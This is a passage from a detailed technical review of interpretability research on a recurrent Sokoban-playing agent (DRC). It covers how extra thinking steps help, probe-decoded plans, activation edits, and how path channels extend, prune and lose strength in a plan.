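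The value iteration network comes last, probably because it keeps one set of values per square, while in Sokoban the value of standing on a square depends on where all four boxes are. It also had only about 63,000 weights. In 32×32 mazes, where one value per square is enough, it solved 80% of levels after a million training steps and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, it solved 97% and the DRC solved 99%.

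The ResNet solves 96% of unfiltered levels even though it starts from scratch on every move, so most of these levels don't require a computation that continues from one move to the next. A high solve rate therefore doesn't show that an agent performs one. *Working Memory Graphs* (2019) describes a different kind of agent that consistently did better than the DRC on the same levels, though its input listed the contents of each square and the walls around it, so it didn't have to interpret pixels.

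Guez and colleagues found that three layers repeated three times worked well everywhere they tried it. A single layer repeated nine times, DRC(1,9), was less effective despite performing the same number of layer updates per move, so repetition evidently can't replace having several different layers. Nine separate layers without repeats learned slowly on unfiltered levels, as they did on medium ones, but ended up about as good as the three repeated layers.

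Networks trained on boards with four boxes were also tested on boards with up to seven. The DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance at seven boxes and the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. I2A had lost 34% in a similar test.

A more recent experiment isolates the benefit of keeping the hidden state between moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) trained ConvLSTM agents that make a single pass through their layers on each move. Some agents kept the hidden state and others reset it before every move, with about the same computation per move. The agents that kept it earned higher returns at all three computation budgets and needed only two to four layers to perform best. Without it, agents with the largest budget were still improving at 16 layers. Because an LSTM's memory might give the first group an unfair advantage, the researchers repeated the test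 with simpler layers that differed only in whether one connection carried the last move's result forward. The agents with that connection again needed fewer layers.

These networks were trained separately, but the comparison makes it plausible that an agent spreads a computation over several moves. If so, an agent that has to move at the start of a level acts before it has finished that computation.

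### How much waiting helps

In their waiting experiment, Guez and colleagues tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels and found a gain of about 5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels for 2 billion steps and repeated the test. Their set-up differed in some details. The picture had one pixel per square, each move cost 0.1 (ten times as much as in 2019), and the agent had no action for standing still. The final network solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium validation levels without waiting. (The 91.5% that Guez and colleagues report for medium levels comes from a DRC(3,3) trained on medium levels, so it isn't comparable.)

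Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, a net gain equal to about a fifth of the levels the network would otherwise fail. For comparison, the second billion steps of training had raised the success rate by 6.2 points. The six steps add 18 ticks at the start of a level, as many as the agent uses for six moves.

A later paper gives a different account of this number. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 2019 result as a gain of 4.7% from feeding the network the first observation ten times. But Guez and colleagues gave only the rounded 5%, for waits of up to ten steps, and the 4.7 appears in the replication with six steps and a plot of the replication's own success rates. Six is almost certainly right. The later paper seems to have combined the replication's number with the length of the original wait.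 (The replication may have invited the mistake, since it introduces its own result with the words "As shown by Guez et al.")

The difference matters little in practice because the curve is fairly flat in that range. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the replication, describes a curve that rises up to six steps and then plateaus or declines slightly. In the full paper, the decline starts at 16 steps.

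This kind of decline is called overthinking. Nobody has established its cause in the DRC, but the training conditions may explain it. The replication's agent could receive the same picture twice in a row only by walking into a wall or pushing a box that couldn't move, so training did little to prepare it for a picture that stays the same for 20 steps. Repeated updates might slowly push the hidden state outside the range the weights can handle. The DRC's updates, like those of a trained value iteration network, aren't guaranteed to converge.

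### Which levels it rescues

Taufeeque and colleagues found the shortest solution of each level with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines the most promising positions first. They grouped the levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer shortest solutions on average, but the number of thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to examine.

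This is what one would expect if the network uses the ticks to extend a plan. A long route takes many ticks to build even if there are few wrong turns, whereas A* has to do a lot of work when there are many plausible alternatives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the work A* does also depends on its rule for judging which positions are promising, which adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target and ignores walls. A network could also be searching, but with a better rule, and so find different levels difficult than A* does.

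The smaller DRC(1,1) also solves more levels when given extra thinking steps, even though each step adds only one pass through one layer. But as the number of thinking steps grows, the additional levels it solves do not have longer solutions on average. Extra time apparently helps this network avoid some mistakes without letting it solve longer puzzles.

The agent's mistakes are mostly premature pushes. In the levels that the DRC(3,3) solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, the agent without thinking time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. With thinking time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth one sooner. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking time pushes a box one square to the right, and while pushing a second box it blocks a third from reaching its target. After six thinking steps, it puts the second box on its target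 first, which leaves room for the other two.

The agent's impatience looks like a failure to foresee the consequence of an early push, rather than an effect of discounting. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, so the reward of 10 for finishing a level 30 moves from now (the median solution length in the unfiltered training set) is worth about 4. Pushing a box onto a target now earns only 1, so an agent that knew the push would make the level unsolvable would do better to wait.

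Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the extra time lets the network form a more complete solution, and their probes did find longer and more accurate plans in the hidden state as thinking went on. The main rival explanation is that waiting merely lets the blank hidden state settle into its normal range. If so, a few moves of ordinary play should have the same effect, and the agent already takes more than six steps on average, or at least 18 ticks, to push its first box when nobody makes it wait. This timing argument is suggestive at best, since an average over all levels is weak evidence about the levels where the agent pushes too soon, which are the ones that waiting helps it solve.

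Thinking also makes some solutions worse. In another of the paper's examples, the agent solves the level with or without the extra steps, but after six thinking steps it starts with a different box and has to double back. The 4.7-point gain is an average over many levels, and more ticks don't improve every decision.

### How the benefit changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time throughout training as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none. Most of the benefit had appeared by 70 million steps, less than 4% of training. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Bush and colleagues likewise found that the ability to benefit from extra computation emerges during training alongside the plans their probes detect.

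The benefit of thinking time declines on medium levels, although a network that was getting better at planning might be expected to gain more from it. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learns when it needs to think on medium levels and becomes less short-sighted by default. The trained agent does sometimes walk in circles before touching a box, which gives it extra ticks and makes a forced wait partly redundant.

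Another, simpler explanation is that fewer failures were left for thinking time to turn into successes. On medium levels, the network's success rate without waiting rose from 47.9% after 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end, so its failures fell by more than half. If thinking time always fixed the same share of failures, its benefit would also have fallen by more than half, with no change in how the network uses its ticks. This effect is weaker on hard levels, where many more failures remain. Both explanations could be true, and plotting the share of failures fixed, rather than the difference in success rates, would help to separate them.

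### Bigger boards

If thinking steps lengthen plans, they should matter most on puzzles larger than any seen in training. The DRC can't play these unmodified because its output layer accepts only a 10×10 board. Its convolutional layers work on any board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues kept those and replaced the output layer. They trained linear probes to read the agent's next move at every square, then trained a small formula to combine the readings into one move. On medium levels, the new output matched the old one 77.9% of the time.

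They tested the result on a public collection of human-designed levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the original board, 38 of 203 with one side longer than ten squares, and 64 of 484 with both sides longer. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training level. Some failures presumably come from the makeshift output rather than the planning.

They also varied the thinking time from 2 to 128 steps, doubling it each time. In most groups of levels, two to four steps helped a little and further steps did not help. In a group made for children, for example, two steps raised the success rate from 86.9% to 93.4%. The exception was XSokoban, a much harder group of 40 levels. The agent solved one of them without thinking time and a second only with 128 thinking steps, which is 384 ticks before the first move. Since 64 steps were not enough, it needed between 65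 and 128.

That level is a striking case, but it is only one, and a few lucky successes are likely with so many levels and several thinking times for each. The collection also includes a level with the opposite result, which the agent solves with 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more.

A more systematic test used levels in which the agent must push boxes through a long zigzag of vertical lanes. These levels require a long route but little choice, so they should be ideal for a network that extends its plan a little further on every tick. The agent solved them up to a size of 15×15. At 16×16 and above, it failed however long it waited. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route, so extra ticks evidently can't extend a plan indefinitely. The same network can handle a 40×40 level after researchers strengthen the weights that extend its plans, so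 the original network probably fails because long plans fade before they are complete.

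## How the Sokoban agent's plan grows during extra steps

Waiting raises the DRC's success rate, but we can't tell from that alone what the network does while it waits. One explanation is lookahead, in which each tick extends a plan and a longer wait lets the network account for more distant consequences. If so, the number of ticks it needs should grow with the distance to the consequence that matters, and writing the missing part of the plan into the hidden state should give the same benefit without waiting.

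A rival explanation is that the extra ticks only warm up the network by filling its blank hidden state. If so, the network should need about the same number of ticks on every level.

Another rival explanation is that the extra steps help by delaying the agent's move. The network's first outputs may favour the nearest push on any board, and if this tendency fades with time, a forced wait stops the agent from making an irreversible mistake. The hidden state must change during the wait, since the same hidden state and picture would produce the same move, but on this account the change is unrelated to the level's layout. This explanation predicts a similar wait for every level, and that an agent that moves at once will push too early whatever plan it holds.

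### A plan made of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long as the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. It solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. They guessed that such a network would store its plan square by square, and they trained probes to read two concepts at each square:

- Agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
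- Box push direction is the concept read by the probe described earlier: which way a box will next leave the square, or "never".

The first concept concerns moves onto a square and the second moves off it, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up, onto a target. The box push direction is "right" for the box's starting square and the next one, "up" for the square where the box turns, and "never" for the target.

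These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, recorded each layer's memory grid after the last tick of every step, and trained a separate probe for each layer. They then tested the probes on 1,000 episodes of levels the agent had not trained on.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could label most squares correctly without identifying any of the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For a single class such as "up", precision P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "up" squares that it identifies. The class's F1 score is 2PR/(P+R). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, so a rare direction counts as much as "never". A box probe given only the contents of a single square on the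 raw board scored 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on "right" and 0 on the other three directions, for a macro F1 of 0.25.

These are the macro F1 scores for probes that read a single square, averaged here from the scores for each class:

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

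Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of squares doubled their score for boxes on the raw board, to 0.52, but raised their score on layer 2 only from 0.93 to 0.95. The network evidently stores most of the information about a square at that square.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. They trained probes that read a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be a map of arrows that shows which way a box will leave a square, but not when. If the agent will cross a square twice, the map holds only the next crossing.

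### How the arrows change from tick to tick

To test how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the fifteen ticks. Macro F1 rose with the number of ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same growth in their own network, with probes that they had trained on its play in hard levels. They also measured the plan's length by following the chains of arrows that start at the boxes. Length and accuracy both increased over the thinking steps, and also from tick to tick within a step. The finished plan extends a long way. The box probe gave the right direction for at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, although the median solution in the unfiltered training levels is only 30 steps long. (The probe data left out the first five steps of each episode, when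 the plan is still forming. The 90% also counts only moves that took place, so it doesn't include any false arrows on squares that no box ever left.)

The rising curve is consistent with lookahead but doesn't rule out the rival explanations. Macro F1 here measures how well the arrows agree with what the agent does later, so a bad plan scores well if the agent follows it. The agent acts on its hidden state at the end of the wait, so readings taken near the end should match its moves better even if the hidden state had only been drifting. Bush and colleagues also trained their probes on activations from ordinary play. A nearly blank hidden state would differ from that training data, which would make the first few scores low under the warm-up explanation too.

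Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows at each tick on levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see. Chains of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several chains can grow during the same tick. Some chains also change. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of the boxes could reach. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the other box's arrows switched to a different target. In another level, the first tick produced a short route down a corridor that the box would have blocked, and later ticks replaced it with a longer route that works.

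The researchers also altered levels while the agent was playing. When they put a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in some levels and stayed as they were in others. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops changing them. When they removed the agent from the board, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the whole plan vanished many steps later, for reasons nobody has explained.

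These are selected examples, and the network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. In another level, with two equally good paths, the agent walks three steps to the right, returns to where it started and then goes left.

### Corridors of four lengths

Bush and colleagues tested whether how long the agent needs to wait depends on the level. They used the corridor trap described earlier, in which an easy push at the mouth cuts the agent off from the box at the far end, and varied the distance to that box. The agent starts next to the first box, so its first move can make the level unsolvable. The researchers designed eight such levels, made a version of each for corridor lengths of 2, 6, 10 and 14, and then rotated and reflected them all.

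They counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length. The last column includes the three ticks that come before any move:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(Two of the published figures don't agree. The results mention a corridor of length 4, but there were no such corridors, so the table assumes that this should be 6. Eight designs in eight orientations would also make 64 levels of each length, while Bush and colleagues report 80, the number that ten designs would give. Neither discrepancy affects the trend.)

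The network needs roughly three more ticks for four more squares of corridor, so its plan grows by about 1.3 squares per tick. The true figure could be anywhere between about one and two, because the experiment added ticks only in threes and tested only four lengths. The estimate also assumes that the plan grows at a steady speed, and the speed may differ in open rooms or for box routes.

The network can pass information faster than this, at three squares per tick, including diagonally and through walls. A corridor of length 14 has to bend to fit on an 8×8 board, so its far end is at most seven squares from its entrance, and information can travel that far within an ordinary step. Information about the distant box could therefore reach the entrance before the agent's first move, yet the agent still makes the wrong push. The extra ticks must be needed for a slower process, which could be tracing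 a route around the bends.

The decoded arrows also fit this account. In Bush and colleagues' examples with corridors of length 14, the plan after three ticks has the agent walk straight into the box and push it onto the target. Over the following ticks, a chain of arrows for the agent's own path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the chain reaches the target at the corridor's mouth, the arrow beside the agent changes, and the agent pushes the box out of the way.

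Neither rival explanation accounts for these results by itself. The hidden state is blank at the start of every level, so warming up should take as long for a short corridor as for a long one, and a general tendency to push too soon should fade at the same rate in both. The results for the shortest corridors are particularly hard for either to explain. Without any wait, the agent avoided the tempting push in at least half of those levels, so three ticks from a blank state were often enough, and the agent's first move isn't always hasty.

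The experiment's 64 tests are not independent, because they use rotated copies of only eight designs. Long winding corridors may also be rarer in the training levels than short ones, and the network might process unfamiliar layouts more slowly for reasons unrelated to lookahead.

### Writing the missing step into the plan

The test in which Bush and colleagues edited the third layer, so that the agent took a long path instead of its usual short one, was part of a larger experiment. It covered all three layers and included another 200 levels, in which the agent can push one of the boxes along a short or a long route. The edits were of the same kind, with "never" vectors along the short option and a direction vector at the start of the long one. These are the success rates when the researchers edited one layer at a time:

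| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's path varied widely between sets of vectors, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Apparently, damaging the activations along the short path can be enough to divert the agent. The box results at layer 3 are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced the long route there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also changed to the long option after the edit, so the edit seems to have altered the plan as well as the next move.

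When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and marked only the start of the long option, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the network plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, while it builds box routes more by extending them.

These levels show that the arrows steer the agent, but the agent could already solve them. A second set, the Cutoff levels, tests the value of waiting more directly. These are the 200 corridor traps, made from 25 designs, that the agent never solves without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues tried adding arrows to the agent's plan instead of giving it those steps. One version added an arrow for the agent's path at the mouth of the corridor, marking that square as one the agent will walk through. Another added an arrow pointing the box out of the way, and a third added both. They repeated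 the edit at every tick until the agent moved the box.

When the vectors were added at a suitable layer and strength, the agent solved levels that it had always failed without thinking steps. The arrow for the agent's path is the more informative edit, because the arrow for the box practically gives the agent the right move. The path arrow only marks the mouth of the corridor as part of the agent's path, so the network still has to work out that the box mustn't go there and where to push it instead. When the agent has time to think, the backward chain reaches this arrow last. The path arrow worked very well at layer 2, where the box arrow did no better than random vectors, but at layer 3 the box arrow worked much better. Bush and colleagues infer that, at layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and the boxes' routes.

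The edited agent succeeds without any forced wait, so a delay isn't necessary. The edit fills in only one arrow and leaves the rest of the hidden state to develop as usual, so a blank hidden state can't be what normally stops the agent. This is probably the best evidence that the wait helps by supplying a particular part of a plan. Warm-up and delay could still contribute to the gain on ordinary levels, where mistakes have many causes and no one has measured how many come from an unfinished plan.

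Taufeeque and colleagues criticise Bush and colleagues' interventions for using toy levels, most of which they think don't need long-term planning, though Bush and colleagues did test their probes on ordinary levels. For their own interventions, Taufeeque and colleagues sampled 24,000 cases from hard levels and scaled each edit to the existing activations. Their box edits succeeded 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% under a more lenient test that accepts any of the alternative directions. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, such as against a wall.

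When the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In a nearly empty level, for example, the agent followed the edited arrows for four steps and then took a shorter route. The agent can depart from stored arrows because the network keeps recomputing them from the board. This makes single edits a hard test, since the arrows on neighbouring squares still belong to the old plan and can conflict with the new one.

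### Plans during training and in other agents

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only when given five thinking steps. The copies with more accurate probes also gained more from the thinking steps. Copies whose plans improved most between the first and fifteenth ticks also tended to solve more additional levels with the thinking steps.

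Both correlations support lookahead, but many of a network's abilities improve together early in training, so any two are likely to be correlated. The count of additional levels also leaves out levels that the agent solves without extra steps but fails with them. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from extra steps changing the agent's moves more or less at random, which would make it solve some levels it had failed and fail others it had solved.

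The probes also found both concepts in a DRC(9,1) and a DRC(1,9) trained for 100 million steps, and both agents' plans became more accurate during the thinking steps. Five thinking steps give each agent 45 more sequential layer updates, the same as for DRC(3,3). With these steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) an additional 0.8%, which is small enough to be chance. A more accurate plan evidently doesn't guarantee many more solved levels, perhaps because the improvements don't always affect the move that would have ruined the level.

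In the nine-layer agent, the box probe was somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the box's route succeeded far more often at layer 6. The layer where a probe works best is therefore not necessarily the layer that matters most. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers carry a copy of the plan, but only one of them changes it.

The small DRC(1,1) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained shows the same pattern more weakly. Its plan grows longer and more accurate over thinking steps, but the probe is worse at predicting box moves far in the future. This fits their earlier finding that extra time doesn't help this network with longer puzzles. Bush and colleagues also found arrows in a ResNet, where the plan improves from layer to layer because the network has no hidden state to carry it forward.

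All these agents play Sokoban, which suits this kind of plan unusually well. Each square of the board has its own place in the hidden state, most moves affect only neighbouring squares, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. As a first test elsewhere, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. In their conference slides, they report what they describe as preliminary evidence of a different type of planning, which runs forward from the present and looks a variable distance ahead. That would make sense in a game with no single target square to work back from.

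### Do the changing arrows amount to search?

Bush and colleagues think the network searches. They compare the way its plan grows to bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two meet, and they read the corrected routes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because their definition of search requires comparing the predicted values of several plans.

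The researchers looked directly for separate values for competing routes. A probe that read the whole hidden state explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's estimate of its future return. But averaging the activations over the board first gave nearly the same result, so the probe was probably just estimating how many squares the agent would still step on. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41% and 79% of the variance and showed no sign of separate values for competing routes. The researchers saw the arrows for a box change from one plausible route to another, but they never found two complete plans stored at the same time.

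The two teams agree on most of the observations but disagree about what to call them. A network that replaces a bad route with a better one has, in some sense, rejected the first. It could do this by predicting a bad outcome, or by following a simpler rule that erases arrows leading into a wall or toward a target already assigned to another box. Probes do not distinguish these possibilities well, because a probe can find only a concept that someone chose to train it on. If the network stored rejected routes or their values in a form that neither team guessed, both teams would have missed them.

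## How the Sokoban agent's weights extend and prune a plan

To explain how the arrows at one tick become the arrows at the next, we have to look at the weights, because probes don't show this. In *Interpreting learned search*, an early version of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the process through the weights of their own DRC(3,3). They found that short pieces of route appear at boxes and targets, grow by about a square with each convolution, and retreat from dead ends. Where several routes are possible, they compete until one remains. Extra ticks give the network more time for these steps.

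### What the 96 channels hold

Each of the three layers has 32 output channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and gave most of them a label:

| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
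| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels are the path channels. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. (Some channels mark their moves with negative numbers, and many are out of line with the board by a square or two. The researchers corrected for both.)

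Eight of the 30 movement channels are long-term channels, which mark moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The others cover about the next ten steps. Having both types lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. Suppose the agent plans to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term right channel holds the first push and keeps the short-term down channel switched off at that square, while a long-term down channel stores the second push. Once the first box has gone, the short-term right channel turns off and the stored push moves into the short-term down channel. The probes could read only the next push from each square, so they did not detect the stored one.

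The network turns a box's route into an action in several stages. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then add a route from the agent to the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's own square, and the pooled channels spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it.

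To check the labels, the researchers edited channels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choice. They succeeded 99.7% of the time with the pooled-next-action channels and 98.9% with the grid-next-action channels, which is unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output. The box-movement channels scored 86.3%, and the box and agent channels edited together scored 88.1%. The earlier box probe had scored 82.5% on the same lenient kind of test. Each figure has a margin of error of more than two points, so the channels may be no better than the probe for boxes, though they are much better for the agent's own moves.

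### Erasing the plan's memory

If the plan builds up in the path channels, erasing what they have accumulated should do more damage than doing the same to an equal number of other channels. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations of one group of channels at each step with those the network would produce from the previous picture alone, starting from a blank hidden state, so the group kept only what a single step can compute.

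| Channels without older memory | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | 45% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |

The falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate, so they aren't percentage points. (The same appendix describes damage that leaves the network unable to solve anything as a drop of 100%, although the intact network solves only 76.6% of medium levels. The last column applies each fall to that figure.)

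For equal numbers of channels, removing the memory in path channels reduces performance about four times as much as removing it in non-path channels. The 37 non-path channels must also hold some useful memory, since performance still falls when theirs is removed. Without the accumulated plan, the network still solves about a third of medium levels, presumably those where it can build enough of the route in a few ticks.

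### How a route starts and grows

Routes start in the encoder. Because it is linear, the researchers could multiply its two convolutions and a layer's input weights into a single 9×9 kernel from the image to each channel. For most box channels in the first layer, this kernel marks squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction and squares from which a box would approach a target. A plan therefore begins as several short segments, some leading away from boxes and others into targets.

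The extension kernels make the segments longer. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 9, and the encoder has marked squares 1 to 3 and 6 to 8 in a box-right channel. One set of weights copies activation forward, from square 3 to square 4, and another copies it backward, from square 6 to square 5. The two segments now form a complete route. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route turns mainly where it can't continue straight.

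Taufeeque and colleagues compare the extension kernels to a transition model, the part of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. Pushing a box right moves it one square, and the kernels shift activation by exactly that amount. This pattern is clear when the researchers average over many channels, but most of the individual kernels that connect one box-down channel to another don't show it. The kernels also model Sokoban only partially, because they treat each box separately and don't compute a new board after every push.

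Each layer has its own path channels, so a route can grow by several squares per environment step. On a 20×20 level, the segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by what seems to be the fourth tick (the paper's text has "within the first four steps", but the picture it cites shows the fourth tick). That is faster than the 1.3 or so squares per tick that the corridor levels suggested. The encoder supplies several squares at the start. A long corridor on a small board also has to bend, which would slow the growth because the turning weights are weaker.

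The encoder and the entity channels add negative values at walls, at targets and next to boxes, which stop the extension kernels from continuing a route through walls or past its target. As the agent carries out the plan, similar negative values delete each move it has just made.

### Two equally good routes

The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Counting ticks from the start of the episode, the plan develops as follows:

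- By tick 2, the encoder has started both routes. On the box's own square, the down and right channels are about equally active.
- From tick 2 to tick 8, the straight and turning kernels extend the routes, until negative values stop them at the target or an obstacle.
- At tick 6, the down channel wins on the box's square, and the right channel shuts off there.

One direction wins because, at any given square, each short-term box channel's weights strengthen its own direction and weaken the others. A small lead is enough, as an example with made-up weights shows. Suppose each direction's new activation is 1.5 times its old one minus half of its rival's. If down starts at 0.50 and right at 0.48, the next values are 0.51 and 0.47, and the gap doubles on every update. After five updates, down is at 0.81 and right at 0.17. In the real network, down strengthens itself slightly more than right does,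 which breaks the tie.

Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a push planned for much later can stay in the plan even though it conflicts with the next push.

When the researchers set the weights between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never chose between them. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that level. It also suggests that thinking steps help by giving the network time to choose a route, as well as by allowing longer plans. The agent makes its first move after tick 3, before the network has chosen. If the agent starts beside a box and a wrong choice would do more harm than it does here, it may have to push the box before the network has settled on a route.

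### Why shorter routes usually win

The agent usually picks the shorter of two routes, although nothing in the path channels measures length. Both routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects the box and target sooner. Its activations then get stronger and suppress the longer route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a route's length or how soon it connects determines which route wins, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote most of both routes into the starting hidden state. When each route had two squares missing, both reached the target, but the longer one won because it arrived along a straight stretch and had stronger activations. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the shorter one won. The route that connects first therefore seems to win, with activation strength deciding ties. This was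 a single level with an artificial starting state, but the result would be hard to explain if the network were comparing lengths.

Value iteration also favours short routes, but it does so because it discounts future rewards, and this preference remains however long the algorithm runs. The DRC favours a shorter route because it finishes planning that route first, so a longer route can win if the DRC starts planning it early enough.

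### Retreating from dead ends

Extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route and weakens it square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking, after the step where a search program abandons a failed path and returns to the last choice.

In one case on the 20×20 level, a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. It goes straight because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It turns at the next wall, then hits another. Negative values travel back from there to the junction and weaken the straight branch. The turn not taken at the junction then becomes active, and the new branch grows until it meets the route coming from the box.

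When the researchers forced the activations near the final wall to be positive, the retreat didn't happen, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because the competition between directions also produces negative values in those channels.

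The edit is a lenient test of the theory because it replaces a negative influence with a positive one of the same size, which might sustain the planned square regardless of what was suppressing it. Setting the neighbour to zero would be a stricter test. The example with the wall is still persuasive because the edited network made the specific mistake that the theory predicts.

This kind of pruning takes extra time because the network must follow the wrong branch to its end, pass back the information that it fails, and build a replacement. A level with a tempting dead end can therefore need more ticks than you would expect from the length of its solution.

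### Why long plans fade

On large boards, a route's activations weaken as the route gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the same level, the original network's plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where its weights just had to be strong enough for short routes.

The researchers therefore multiplied the weights that carry the hidden state between layers and ticks by 1.2. The network then solved the 40×40 level, although without the change it had solved the 20×20 version and failed at 30×30. It also solved the zigzag levels up to 25×25, where the limit had been 15×15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solves the 40×40 level. Its appendix reports 1.2 and shows the failure at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right.)

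An example with invented numbers shows how such a small change can matter so much. If a route keeps 80% of its activation with each new square, only 11% is left after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the rate to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow until something caps them, and negative values may no longer be strong enough to reverse a wrong turn. The real network is more complicated, but it would have a similar trade-off, in which weights that sustain a plan for longer also make it harder to abandon.

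Extra ticks can't make up for fading, as the larger zigzag levels showed. Each tick extends the route, but the additions become too weak to matter.

The experiment is good evidence that fading limits the plan, since a change chosen to fix the problem worked. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the weights that carry the hidden state, including those for competition between directions. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

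### The same structure in other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same features in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. They labelled the channels automatically, based on how well each predicted future moves. This method was imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for finding the hand-labelled box and agent channels in the original network. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, and extension kernels that worked forward and backward. They report competition between directions in "most networks" in the paper's text, but in all of them in a figure caption.

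In the original network, the average weights for the competition acquired the right signs after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The measure used can't show how strong the mechanism was then, because it reaches its maximum as soon as the signs are right, however small the weights are. The weights kept growing afterwards, and most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps, which fits a mechanism that forms first and then gains strength.

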